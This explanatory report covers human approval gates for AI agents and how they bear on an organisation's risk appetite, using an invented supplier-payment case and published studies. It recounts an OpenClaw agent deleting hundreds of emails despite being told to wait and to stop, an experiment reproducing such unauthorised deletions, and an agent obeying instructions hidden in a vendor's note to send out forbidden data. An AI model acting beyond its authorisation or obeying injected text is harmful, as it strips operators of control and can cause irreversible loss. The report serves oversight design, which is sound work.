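# Human approval of AI agents' high-risk actions, and its effect on an organisation's risk appetite

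## What is an approval loop, and what is risk appetite?

An approval loop is an arrangement in which an AI agent stops before a risky step and waits for a person to approve, stop or change it. Software logs the answers, which can later be used to decide what the agent may do without asking. In corporate risk management, risk appetite means the amount and type of risk that an organisation's leaders will take in pursuit of its aims. The two are connected wherever an agent can move money, delete data, publish text or install software on an organisation's behalf. Leaders decide how much loss is acceptable, perhaps once a year, while the people who answer the agent's requests accept or refuse small amounts of that risk throughout the day.

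An imaginary company buys from several hundred suppliers. An AI agent reads their invoices, compares them with the company's orders and prepares 200 payments a day. A clerk in the accounts department reviews the payments. The board has set a limit on how much the company may lose in a year through payments it should not have made, whether to a fraudster, to the wrong account or twice for the same invoice.

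### What an agent is and what it produces

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools that act on the world. The language model at its centre produces only text, so it is only one part of the agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, divides such a system into four parts: the model, the surrounding software (which it calls the harness), the environment in which actions take effect, and the user or institution that delegates authority. The harness gives the model its instructions and memory, handles credentials and determines which operations are available. The agent works in a loop in which the model picks a step, the harness carries it out, and the model takes the result into account when it picks the next one.

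A tool call is an agent's request for software to perform one operation. It names the operation and supplies its arguments, which for a payment would be the payee's account number, the amount, the date and the invoice reference. Because the fields are fixed, a program can check whether the agent has the right to make the call and compare the amount with a threshold before anything happens. This makes it practical to build an approval gate, which is a point where software outside the model holds an action until a decision is made. A gate is stronger than an instruction asking the model to consult someone first, because the model may fail to follow the instruction, whereas the gate withholds the payment whatever text the model produces.

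Several other kinds of text surround the call. The plan is the sequence of steps the agent intends to take, such as matching the invoice to an order, checking the bank details and scheduling the payment. The agent may depart from it halfway. The reasoning trace is the text the model produces while working towards an answer, whether or not anyone reads it. The justification is the agent's account of a planned action, written for the reviewer, the person who decides at the gate whether to approve it.

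Suppose the trace for a payment of €8,400 records that the supplier's bank details changed last week, after an email from an unfamiliar address, and that the invoice number matches an order. The justification on the clerk's screen is "Invoice matches order, payment due Friday." This is true, but it omits the email, which the clerk would have wanted to know about. Reading the trace might have helped in this case, but a trace can also mislead. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper on human oversight, note that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

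Zhu and Cai distinguish between the party that delegates authority, the operator who approves actions or takes over, and outsiders who are affected without having delegated anything. In the payments company, the board and the finance director delegate, the clerk approves, and the outsiders are the suppliers waiting to be paid. Mitchell and her co-authors focus on an arrangement common in coding tools, where one person both uses the agent for their own purposes and oversees it. The difference matters for risk appetite because a programmer who approves a command on a private laptop is mostly risking their own work, while the clerk is accepting risk on behalf of an absent board.

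### What makes an action high-risk

Most of what an agent does needs no human approval. Reading an invoice, for example, changes nothing. An action is high-risk because of some combination of the loss it could cause, how hard it would be to undo, its effect on people outside the organisation, and doubt about whether anyone wanted it done.

The size of a loss is the easiest of these to write into a rule, because the amount is a field in the tool call. Judging reversibility requires more knowledge of the context. On Thursday, the clerk can still cancel a payment scheduled for Friday, but money that has reached a fraudster's account abroad seldom comes back. Zhu and Cai place environments on a scale from simulated settings, which an operator can reset, to shared social and physical ones, where effects are hard to reverse. They add that a system's appearance is a poor guide to its place on the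 scale, because an elaborate generated landscape may run inside a resettable simulator, while a short API call may affect a live bank or hospital.

People outside the company are easy to overlook because they do not appear on the approval screen. A supplier whose invoice the agent has misread may go unpaid for a month and never learn why. Zhu and Cai argue that such people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy, which an internal approval gate does not provide.

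Uncertainty about intent comes from ambiguous instructions. "Pay everything overdue" may or may not cover an invoice the company disputes. A payment for that invoice would be correct in every field, and no threshold on amounts would catch it.

These features vary independently. An email to the whole customer list costs nothing to send, but nobody can recall it. Deleting a supplier's record moves no money but may destroy the only copy of a contract. Risk therefore depends on the circumstances of each call, and a payment operation that is normally routine can be dangerous once somebody has tampered with the bank details. Mitchell and colleagues give this as a reason for supervising agents while they run. Developers build agents to handle tasks that nobody has specified step by step, so no test before deployment can cover every sequence of actions an agent might take.

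How much organisations need such supervision depends on what other safeguards they have. In a critical review of representative systems, Zhu and Cai conclude that there is stronger evidence of agents' growing reach than there is that agents complete tasks reliably, recover from errors or have their work independently checked. This comparison is Zhu and Cai's judgement, not a measurement. Companies hope that human approval will fill the gap it describes.

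### The fast cycle and the slow cycle

An approval loop contains two cycles that run at very different speeds. In the fast one, a request comes in and someone decides on it. The model produces a tool call, say the payment of €8,400. The harness checks the call against its rules, finds that payments to this supplier need approval, holds the call and puts a request in the clerk's queue with the justification. The clerk approves the call, refuses it or changes it, for example by moving the date. The harness then sends the payment or returns the refusal to the model, which may propose something else. It also logs the request and the decision. The cycle takes seconds if the clerk is at the desk, but a request that arrives after the clerk has gone home waits overnight.

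In the slow cycle, which takes weeks or months, the log of decisions changes what the agent asks later. The simplest mechanism is a standing permission, a saved rule that lets a class of actions run without asking again. For example, after approving the same stationer's invoices thirty times, the clerk ticks a box marked "always allow". Software can also learn from the log to predict which requests the clerk would approve, and let those through. Or a developer can train the model itself on the decisions, so that its next version proposes different actions or words its justifications differently. Mitchell and colleagues warn that careless approvals could feed back into the agent's behaviour in this way.

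A wrong rule in the slow cycle can do more harm than a wrong answer in the fast cycle, because the rule lets through every payment that fits it until somebody notices, while the wrong answer lets through only one bad payment.

Standing permissions can change how much risk a company takes without the board considering the change. Suppose that after a year they cover 150 of the company's 200 daily payments. The clerk had a sensible reason for granting each permission, but was considering only one supplier at a time. Nobody asked the board whether three-quarters of the company's payments should go out without a person seeing them. The result may be no worse than before. Two hundred near-identical requests a day invite approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows many similar and mostly harmless requests, and the clerk may well review the remaining 50 more carefully. But the level of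 risk has changed, in one direction or the other, and the board's limit is still the same.

### Where the "human in the loop" comes from

The person who approves or rejects an agent's action is commonly called the "human in the loop". Human oversight is a wider term that also covers people who only monitor a system or override it afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues find that "human in the loop" combines three older ideas of the human's role. In aviation, the human is an operator who must prevent unintended harm. The paper cites Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) for the observation that the more an automated system can do, the more the operator's skill and awareness decay, so that the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises a consequential act. In machine learning, the human's responses help to train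 the system, a role that Saleema Amershi and colleagues discussed in a 2014 article on interactive machine learning. In an approval loop, a person can be responsible for all three with a single click. A clerk who approves a payment without opening the invoice has authorised it and produced a training example but has done nothing to prevent harm, and the log entry is identical to one left by a clerk who checked.

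### Risk appetite, tolerance and capacity

The final draft of *Risk management* (2021), a vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives" and adds that the effect can be positive, negative or both. Because the effect can be positive, an organisation can have an appetite for risk. A company that checked every invoice five times would lose very little to fraud, but it would pay its suppliers late and forfeit its discounts.

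The main definitions of risk appetite agree in substance. ISO's older vocabulary, Guide 73 (2009), defines it as the "amount and type of risk" that an organisation "is willing to pursue or retain" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer, 2021). COSO, a joint body of American accounting, finance and auditing associations, defines it in *Understanding and Communicating Risk Appetite* (Rittenberg and Martens, 2012) as the amount of risk, "on a broad level", that an entity will accept in pursuit of value. The Financial Stability Board, an international body, adds a ceiling in its *Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), written mainly with large banks in mind. It defines appetite as the total level and types of risk that an institution will take on within its risk capacity.

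The Board defines risk capacity as the most risk an institution can assume, given its present resources, before it breaches the constraints set by regulation, its operations, and its obligations to customers and others. An organisation can misjudge its capacity, but being willing to take more risk does not increase it. The organisation chooses its risk appetite, and a prudent board of directors sets it well below capacity.

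Definitions of risk tolerance vary. COSO defines it as the acceptable variation around a specific objective, preferably measured in the same units as the objective. The Financial Stability Board avoids the term for clarity and uses only "risk appetite" and "risk limits", which are quantitative measures that divide the overall appetite among business lines and types of risk. The Government Finance Function's *Risk Appetite Guidance Note* (2021), written for the British public sector, notes that people often use appetite and tolerance interchangeably. It distinguishes between an optimal position, the level of risk at which an organisation aims to operate, and a tolerable position, the level at which it is willing to operate. COSO's definition suits approvals best because it ties tolerance to one measurable objective, such as keeping payment losses under a given sum.

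Rittenberg and Martens give an example of a written statement of risk appetite from a financial company. Losses on impaired loans should not exceed 0.25% of the loan portfolio, and the company expects significant remedial action if they exceed 0.28%. The first figure is the appetite, and the band between the two figures is the tolerance. On a €1 billion portfolio, the company would accept losses of up to €2.5 million and expect significant remedial action above €2.8 million.

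Many statements rely more on words, and few organisations have a single appetite for all risks. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Risk and Compliance Management Framework* (2026) uses a scale from "no appetite" to "high". The bank has no appetite for compliance risk, with zero tolerance for wilful or negligent breaches, but its appetite for financial risk ranges from limited to high because it cannot carry out monetary policy without exposure to markets. To make such words usable, the bank's *Risk Management Policy* (2025) attached indicators to them. Each indicator has two thresholds: a trigger, which gives early warning while the risk is still acceptable, and a tolerance, here meaning the upper limit, which calls for immediate action.

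Under the Financial Stability Board's principles, the board of directors approves the risk appetite statement, and the chief executive, chief risk officer and chief financial officer turn it into targets and constraints for the business. Lower-level managers contribute to the discussion but don't make the decision. The Government Finance Function also wants changes to be transparent, so an organisation should record the justification and evidence for any decision that takes it outside its risk appetite.

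The following figures for the payments company are invented for illustration. Its agent prepares 200 payments a day, averaging €2,000 each, which comes to 50,000 payments worth €100 million over a year of 250 working days. The board accepts losses of up to 0.05% of that total, or €50,000 a year, and wants a report from the finance director once losses pass €40,000. The company's capacity is far larger, since it could lose perhaps €2 million before breaking the terms of its bank loans. Sending 25 average payments, or a single payment of €50,000, to the wrong account would use up the board's limit.

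The company does not know how many of the 200 requests are bad on a given day. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Payment fraud increases by 27% to reach €179 million in 2025* (2026) puts fraud at about 1 in 10,000 payment transactions. At that rate the clerk would see one fraudulent request every fifty working days, or five a year. If all five were of average size and all got through, they would cost €10,000. This estimate could be too high or too low, because the Irish figure is not specific to supplier payments and leaves out the agent's own errors, such as paying an invoice twice. Fraudsters also have no reason to ask for average amounts. In Ireland the number of fraudulent transactions barely rose in 2025, while their total value rose by more than a quarter.

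The €50,000 limit is the company's stated risk appetite for payment losses. The company's revealed risk appetite is the level of risk implied by what the clerk actually approves. The clerk approves or rejects one supplier at a time, and the approval screen shows no estimate of how much of the €50,000 each approval puts at risk.

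## How does an agent stop for approval, and what can the reviewer do?

At an approval gate, the harness waits for the reviewer's decision. The model has already finished producing its text when the reviewer sees the request, and it does nothing more until the harness sends it a result.

Developers can use a framework that provides this mechanism. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* documents an open-source framework for building agents, OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* covers the company's Agents SDK, and Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* covers agents that run on Cloudflare's network. All three describe much the same sequence.

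### From request to payment

Suppose a company holds any payment to a supplier whose bank details changed in the past seven days. An €8,400 payment to Lindqvist Paper, whose bank details changed last Thursday, is due on Friday. On Wednesday morning the model proposes a call to the payment tool, and the software running the agent intercepts it. By default, LangChain's software does this after the model has responded and before any tool runs, checking each call against a policy that the developer wrote. The policy can apply to every call to a tool or only to calls with certain arguments.

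The harness then saves the conversation so far, the pending call and any decisions people have already made. The agent does not have to keep running while it waits, and Cloudflare's workflows can hold a request for months. The JavaScript edition of OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* warns developers to keep secrets out of the application data that the SDK saves with the run.

The framework then returns the request to the company's own application, which puts it in a reviewer's queue. The reviewer should be a named person with the authority to spend the sum. In one of Cloudflare's code samples, the approve button sends the word "admin" as the approver's identity. If a company copied the sample unchanged, its log would not show which person approved each request.

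When the clerk answers, the software should record the decision before acting on it, as another Cloudflare sample does. If the system crashes between the two steps, the company has a recorded approval but no payment, which is easier to fix than a payment with no recorded approval.

Finally, the harness reloads the saved run, checks the call again and sends the payment. A gate can fail at this step without anyone noticing. LangChain warns that its software repeats the policy test when the agent resumes. If the test no longer requires approval, the tool runs even if the reviewer refused. Lindqvist's new bank details are six days old when the agent makes its request on Wednesday. If the clerk is away until Friday and then refuses the payment, the details are eight days old, the seven-day rule no longer applies, and the payment goes out. To prevent this, the developer has to base the test on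 something that cannot change during the wait, such as the age of the details when the agent made the request.

A tool can also run twice, according to LangChain. If an application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the other answers can run while their requests still appear as pending. A clerk who then answers those requests again would pay the same invoices twice.

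### What the reviewer can answer

The reviewer's simplest option is to approve the call once. The call then runs with the arguments the model proposed, the model receives the result, and the agent continues its task. In OpenAI's SDK, this approval covers a single call, so another payment to Lindqvist an hour later needs its own approval.

A reviewer who tells the agent to proceed and remember may approve more than they expect. The SDK's "always approve" option keeps the tool approved for the rest of the run, whatever the arguments. A clerk who chose it for Lindqvist's €8,400 payment would also approve every later payment in that run, to any account. To limit the approval to Lindqvist, or to sums under €500, the company would have to write a narrower rule.

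If the clerk stops the action, the call does not run and the model receives a message instead of a result. When the reviewer gives no reason, LangChain uses a default message saying that the tool did not run and that the model should not repeat the call unless the user asks. But the agent still has its task and may try to complete it another way, for example by proposing two payments of €4,200 instead of one of €8,400.

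A reviewer who wants to reject the agent's whole approach therefore has to do more than refuse one call. LangChain recommends using the refusal message to tell the agent to give up, check with the user, or look for a less risky way to do the job. The model might not follow that message. OpenAI's "always reject" option refuses every further call to the same tool in that run. In Cloudflare's workflow pattern, the reviewer approves or rejects the entire waiting workflow. The application can also leave the saved run in storage and never resume it.

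LangChain lets the reviewer edit the arguments before the tool runs, so the clerk could put back Lindqvist's old account number. The conversation still contains the model's original call, so the model might treat the change as an error and try to pay the new account as well. LangChain's newer mode, which pauses each call separately, therefore adds a note that a reviewer deliberately replaced the call and that the model should not reissue the original. LangChain still advises keeping edits small. OpenAI's guides describe only approval and rejection, so a clerk using OpenAI's software would reject the payment, explain the correction and wait for a new request.

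Sometimes the clerk only wants to ask why the account number changed, and none of the three frameworks has a separate option for this. LangChain's "respond" option is meant for tools that the agent uses to ask a person something, and the software passes the reply to the model as a successful result. If the clerk used it to ask about the account, the model would receive the question as the output of a completed payment and might mark the invoice as paid. It is safer to refuse the call and put the question in the refusal message. The agent can then look for the answer and submit the payment again as a new request.

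### Why an approval covers one exact action

The facts can change between the request and the payment, which may be hours or days apart. If the tool call contained only Lindqvist's name and the payment software looked up the account number when it sent the money, anyone who altered the supplier's record after the clerk approved the payment could redirect it. The call should therefore contain the account number. Just before paying, the harness should compare the payee, account, amount and date with the approved ones. If any of them differs, the approval is void and the agent has to ask again.

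OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run commands on its user's computer, similarly ties an approval to the exact command, its arguments and the folder it runs in. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to tie the approval to the script file, and refuses to run the command if that file has changed since the approval. Its documentation calls this a best-effort measure that does not cover everything a program might load.

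A change to the tool can also alter what an unchanged call does. If the payment tool counted in cents on Wednesday and in euros on Thursday, it would turn an approved figure of 840,000 into a payment of €840,000 instead of €8,400. For requests that may wait a while, OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with the saved run, so that the run resumes with the matching code.

These checks only catch changes made after the request. If a fraudster had already replaced Lindqvist's account number by Wednesday, the approved and executed payments would match.

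### When nobody answers

In LangChain, an unanswered request stays pending. The money is safe, but the supplier may go unpaid, so the company has to decide what happens when nobody replies. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends that the system "fail closed", which means refusing the action if the review times out or becomes unavailable. The same default suits payments, because otherwise every queued payment would go through unreviewed whenever the clerk was away.

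Cloudflare's samples send a reminder after four hours, escalate to a manager after 24 hours, and time out after seven days. Seven days is too long for an invoice due in two days. The company might pass Lindqvist's payment to a deputy at noon on Thursday, refuse it if nobody has approved it by the end of that day, and warn the finance director that the invoice will be late. The deputy needs authority to approve the sum and access to the same documents as the clerk to check the payment. Another Cloudflare sample, for actions that need several approvers, rejects a second approval from the same person.

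### What the log should record

Cloudflare's sample audit table has six columns: a row number, the workflow, the decision, who made it, when, and an optional reason. The table identifies who was responsible but not what they agreed to, because it omits the amount, the account number and what was on the screen. Cloudflare calls the trail "immutable", but the sample code creates an ordinary database table and does not prevent the same program from changing a row later.

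A more useful entry would cover the request, the review and what happened afterwards. The following entry for the Lindqvist payment is invented and assumes that the clerk approved it on Wednesday.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and run | Request 0143, run 5512 |
| Version | Model, instructions and tool definitions of 1 October 2026 |
| Exact action | Pay Lindqvist Paper €8,400.00 on 9 October, account ending 4471, invoice 20618 |
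| Reason for hold | Bank details changed in the past seven days |
| Justification | "Invoice matches order, payment due Friday." |
| Shown to reviewer | Payee, amount, date, justification, link to invoice |
| Opened by reviewer | Nothing |
| Reviewer | M. Okafor, accounts clerk, may approve up to €10,000 |
| Timing | Requested 7 October, 09:12:30; displayed 11:40:05; decided 11:40:11 (6 seconds) |
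| Answer | Proceed once; no edits; no reason given |
| Check before payment | All details match the approved request |
| Execution | Bank accepted payment, 9 October, 06:00 |
| Later outcome | 30 October: supplier reports non-payment; account belonged to a fraudster; €8,400 lost |

If the log recorded only "approved by M. Okafor", the loss would look like the clerk's fault. The fuller entry shows that the clerk spent six seconds on the request and never opened the invoice, but also that the screen left out the account number and the reason for the hold. The company should fix the screen as well as speak to the clerk. The loss used up about 17% of the board's €50,000 limit for the year, which nobody could work out from the decision alone.

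Some of these fields are weak evidence. Six seconds is too short for a careful check, but a long viewing time may only mean that the clerk took a phone call with the request open. Somebody has to fill in the outcome field later. For refused payments it may stay empty, because the company may never find out whether the payment was genuine.

### An instruction to ask first is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, asked OpenClaw to go through her email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduces. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Between 6:01 and 6:03 pm, she told it three times from her phone to stop, but it kept going, and she had to run to the computer it was working on.

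According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails before Yue killed its processes. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. She called trusting it with her real inbox a "rookie mistake", a remark that Ahmed (2026) also reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*.

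When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Yue believed that the summary had left out her instruction, but she was not certain that this was the whole cause. She had deleted every instruction she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one.

An experiment modelled on the incident supports her explanation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, told an agent to suggest deletions from an inbox but not to act until told. After compaction in each of 100 sessions, they sent a message, such as "continue", that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those, the compaction summary had omitted the instruction to wait.

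When Wang and colleagues restated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions, so preserving the instruction reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. After the incident, Yue's agent wrote that it had saved the approval requirement to its memory as a hard rule, but that rule is also text that the model may fail to follow.

A gate on the delete operation would have held each deletion for approval, regardless of what the summary contained. OpenClaw has a gate for commands, but according to a May 2026 version of its documentation, commands run without approval prompts unless the user tightens the settings. Yue may have had different settings in February.

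Common standards leave the choice to developers as well. The Model Context Protocol (2026), which many agents use to connect to tools, says that there "SHOULD" always be a human able to deny a tool call, which in technical standards is a recommendation rather than a requirement. The protocol does make it practical to add a gate outside the agent. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and forwards, holds or blocks each call.

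### What existing agents let people control

An agent may act without stopping even when its settings say that approval is needed. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot offered three settings for each permission: "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". With "Needs approval" selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the software had marked the call as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic, Claude's developer, on 2 July. A draft does little harm, but they found no way to turn off the automatic review that exempted the call, except by revoking access to the tool.

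The other products varied widely. ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that a permission covered, and offered no way to approve in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which works through a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, also had an automatic reviewer, but it was off by default and the user could see the setting. When switched on, the reviewer applied to every tool in the session. Michael and Roesner could not inspect the internal code of any of these products, and the products change often.

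Only three of the 21 proposals have the user judge actions as they come up. Twelve are meant to reduce the work of setting permissions, for example by accepting rules in plain language or predicting what the user would allow.

Permissions can be hard to take back. Michael and Roesner found that only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Two other proposals update their rules from the user's answers, and the user can't prevent or undo the update. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, a user who had allowed the agent to delete files in a folder could not withdraw that permission within the app. A new session started without the permission, but it still applied if someone reopened the old session.

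## What should the agent show the reviewer?

The clerk who approved the Lindqvist payment could not tell from the screen that the money was going to a new account. A better screen would let the clerk compare what the agent was asked to do with what it is about to do.

### Prompts that hide an action's effect

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive, 49 demonstrate a way to attack an agent, and 83 describe a flaw with no demonstrated impact. Many of the reported problems had more than one cause. Failures of the harness contributed to 218, mistakes by the model to 168, and the user's review to 105.

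In 80 of those 105 reports, actions went ahead on automatic approval, for instance because the user had switched on "YOLO mode", which lets an agent do everything without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, and a few reports fell into both groups. Uninformative prompts typically show a command without its effect. A user who approves "python3 setup.py", which looks like routine installation, lets the script run whatever code it contains. Long commands can be just as opaque. In one example, Codex displayed a dense script that only replaced one word in one file.

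These counts don't measure how often prompts fail, because nobody reports a prompt that worked. Zhong and colleagues argue that the two groups are connected, since people who receive many prompts they cannot interpret eventually allow everything. That is plausible, but these reports alone can't prove it.

### The parts of a justification

An approval request should begin with the user's original instruction, quoted word for word, because a paraphrase may lose a condition. Reviewers also care whether a request fits the task. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 67% said they were less likely to grant a request that did not fit the task. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent also changed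 others, which its permissions allowed but the interviewee had not asked for.

Next, the software should show the exact action, copied from the tool call rather than from the agent's description. It should put the most important field where people look. For a payment to changed bank details, that field is the account number. In the same survey, 34% said they skim requests, 32% said they check the named file and 25% said they focus on the command or title.

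Alongside the exact action, the agent should state its effect in plain words. "Pay account ending 4471" means little to a clerk who doesn't remember the old number, but "this account has never received a payment from us" is hard to misread. The statement could also give the possible loss as a share of the board's annual limit, so that the clerk can consider the company's risk appetite when deciding. For file changes, though not for bank transfers, software can show the reviewer actual effects instead of predictions. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user has seen a list of what the agent modified, deleted or renamed.

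The approval request should link each claim about the action to its evidence and include a list of any evidence the agent looked for but did not find. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a technology company used a web-browsing agent to work out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those six participants noticed.

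An agent often picks one route among several, so the reviewer should see the main alternatives. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that, before a consequential step, the software could offer several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. For the clerk, waiting is usually the useful alternative.

The request should also show whether the user can undo the action and how, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. They reason that deleting a file with a backup is very different from permanently changing a system, even if both appear under the same type of permission. For a scheduled payment, showing the last moment to cancel is more useful than a label such as "reversible".

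The last part of the request is a test that would show the action to be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues propose asking the reviewer "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments. The request could name a specific check, because people often choose uninformative ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but passed the automatic checks shown on the screen, which participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed to fix it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Many had run generic checks that could not have revealed the problem.

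The check in the agent's justification, "Invoice matches order", is of the same kind. It is worth making, but an invoice on which a fraudster has replaced the account number will still pass. An agent might also propose a test that the payment is bound to pass, so the company should decide in advance which test applies to changed bank details.

### A poor request and a good one

The poor request for the Lindqvist payment might read:

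> Pay Lindqvist Paper €8,400.00 on Friday? The invoice matches an approved order and the payment is due. Paying on time will maintain a good relationship with the supplier.

A good request for the same payment, also invented, contains the seven parts.

| Part | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|
| Instruction | "Pay approved invoices when due. Phone the supplier before using new bank details." (Finance director, 12 January) |
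| Exact action | Pay Lindqvist Paper €8,400.00 on Friday 9 October, invoice 20618. **New account: ending 4471. Previous account: ending 2093.** |
| Effect | The money goes to an account we have never paid. If the account is not Lindqvist's, we could lose €8,400, or 17% of this year's limit. |
| Evidence | The bank details changed on 1 October after an email from an address not in the supplier's record (open email). The invoice matches the order (open both). No record found of a phone call to Lindqvist. |
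| Alternative | Hold the payment until Lindqvist confirms the account. The invoice will be late after Friday. |
| Reversibility | We can cancel until 06:00 on Friday. After that, recovery depends on the receiving bank. |
| What would show this is wrong | Lindqvist, called on the number in its 2024 contract, says it did not change its account. |

The poor request is accurate but contains only reasons to approve. The good request includes the same match between invoice and order, alongside the facts that count against paying. It also shows that nobody has carried out part of the finance director's instruction, so the clerk can refuse without judging whether the email looks suspicious. The phone number comes from the old contract because a fraudster could have supplied the one in the email.

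Software can fill in most of the good request from the company's records. The agent needs to write only the alternative and perhaps the statement of effect, so a misleading account from the agent would do less damage. The seven parts take longer to read than two sentences, and a clerk could not read them carefully 200 times a day, so they suit the few payments that a rule singles out, such as those to recently changed accounts.

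### Permitted steps that complete a forbidden workflow

In the Lindqvist case, the warning sign is in the payment itself, but sometimes every field of a request is acceptable and the problem lies in earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all acceptable, but the file contains data the user prohibited the agent from sending.

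A reviewer shown only the final step doesn't see the evidence, while one shown a complete log has to work out which of perhaps a dozen earlier events matters. Hossain and colleagues therefore built an interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A monitor outside the agent records each tool call and tracks where every file came from. If the agent makes a file from several sources, the monitor treats the file as descended from all of them, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them.

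The reviewer sees the user's instruction verbatim, the exact pending action and the file's history. Directly above the decision buttons, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor, and can open the events behind this statement. The interface does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction.

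The study recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on harmless requests and six on harmful ones, for 960 in total. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and procurement. The comparison log listed the same facts as the ledger in time order, so the researchers could test whether organising the evidence had an effect beyond simply providing it.

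| Interface | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) | 16.3 s |
| Description plus exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, instruction and chronological log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) | 33.2 s |

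Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. There were 27 fewer harmful approvals with the log than with the short description, and another 10 fewer with the ledger, which organised the same facts. After adjusting for differences such as task type and workflow length, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. The ledger probably helped, but the data are also compatible with no effect or a slightly harmful one. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

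People who used the ledger also answered 81.7% of comprehension questions correctly, against 76.7% for those who used the log, though that difference is uncertain too. The ledger did not help with violations that depended on a chain of steps. Both groups approved 7 of 30 such requests, perhaps because a single statement compresses the chain too much.

Even with the ledger, reviewers let through about a quarter of the harmful requests and refused about one in seven harmless ones. Half the requests in the study were harmful, which may have kept people alert. A clerk who sees a fraudulent payment only every few months could do much worse. The ledger also takes longer to read, so at the study's median times, 200 decisions would take about 111 minutes, compared with about 54 minutes with the short description.

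Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitor without human reviewers, using two agents built on small open models. When nothing blocked them, the agents caused forbidden effects in 52 and 58 of 120 attack runs. When the software blocked every action that the monitor flagged or could not assess, those numbers fell to 6 and 7, and each agent completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. This suggests that software should handle clear violations and people should review the cases it cannot settle. However, the monitor depends on complete records. With partial records, blocking everything it could not assess reduced the share of harmless tasks completed to 76.7%.

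### Why explanations can increase agreement with wrong advice

More facts helped in that study, but an explanation also gives the reviewer reasons to accept a conclusion. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested how explanations affect people who receive advice from an AI system. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so blindly following it was not the best strategy. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation.

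For beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. When people also saw an explanation of the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, which helped when the AI was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The pattern was the same for the logic questions. For book reviews, however, people did better with explanations than without them when the AI was wrong, possibly because its mistakes there were easier to spot.

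The logic questions show how an explanation can mislead. One of the researchers wrote a short supporting argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, in the style of a test-preparation book. When the AI picked a wrong answer, it came with a competent argument. Checking whether an argument is coherent is easier than checking whether its premises are true or whether it has left something out, and fluent writing helps an argument pass the easier check. An explanation can mislead in this way even if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer.

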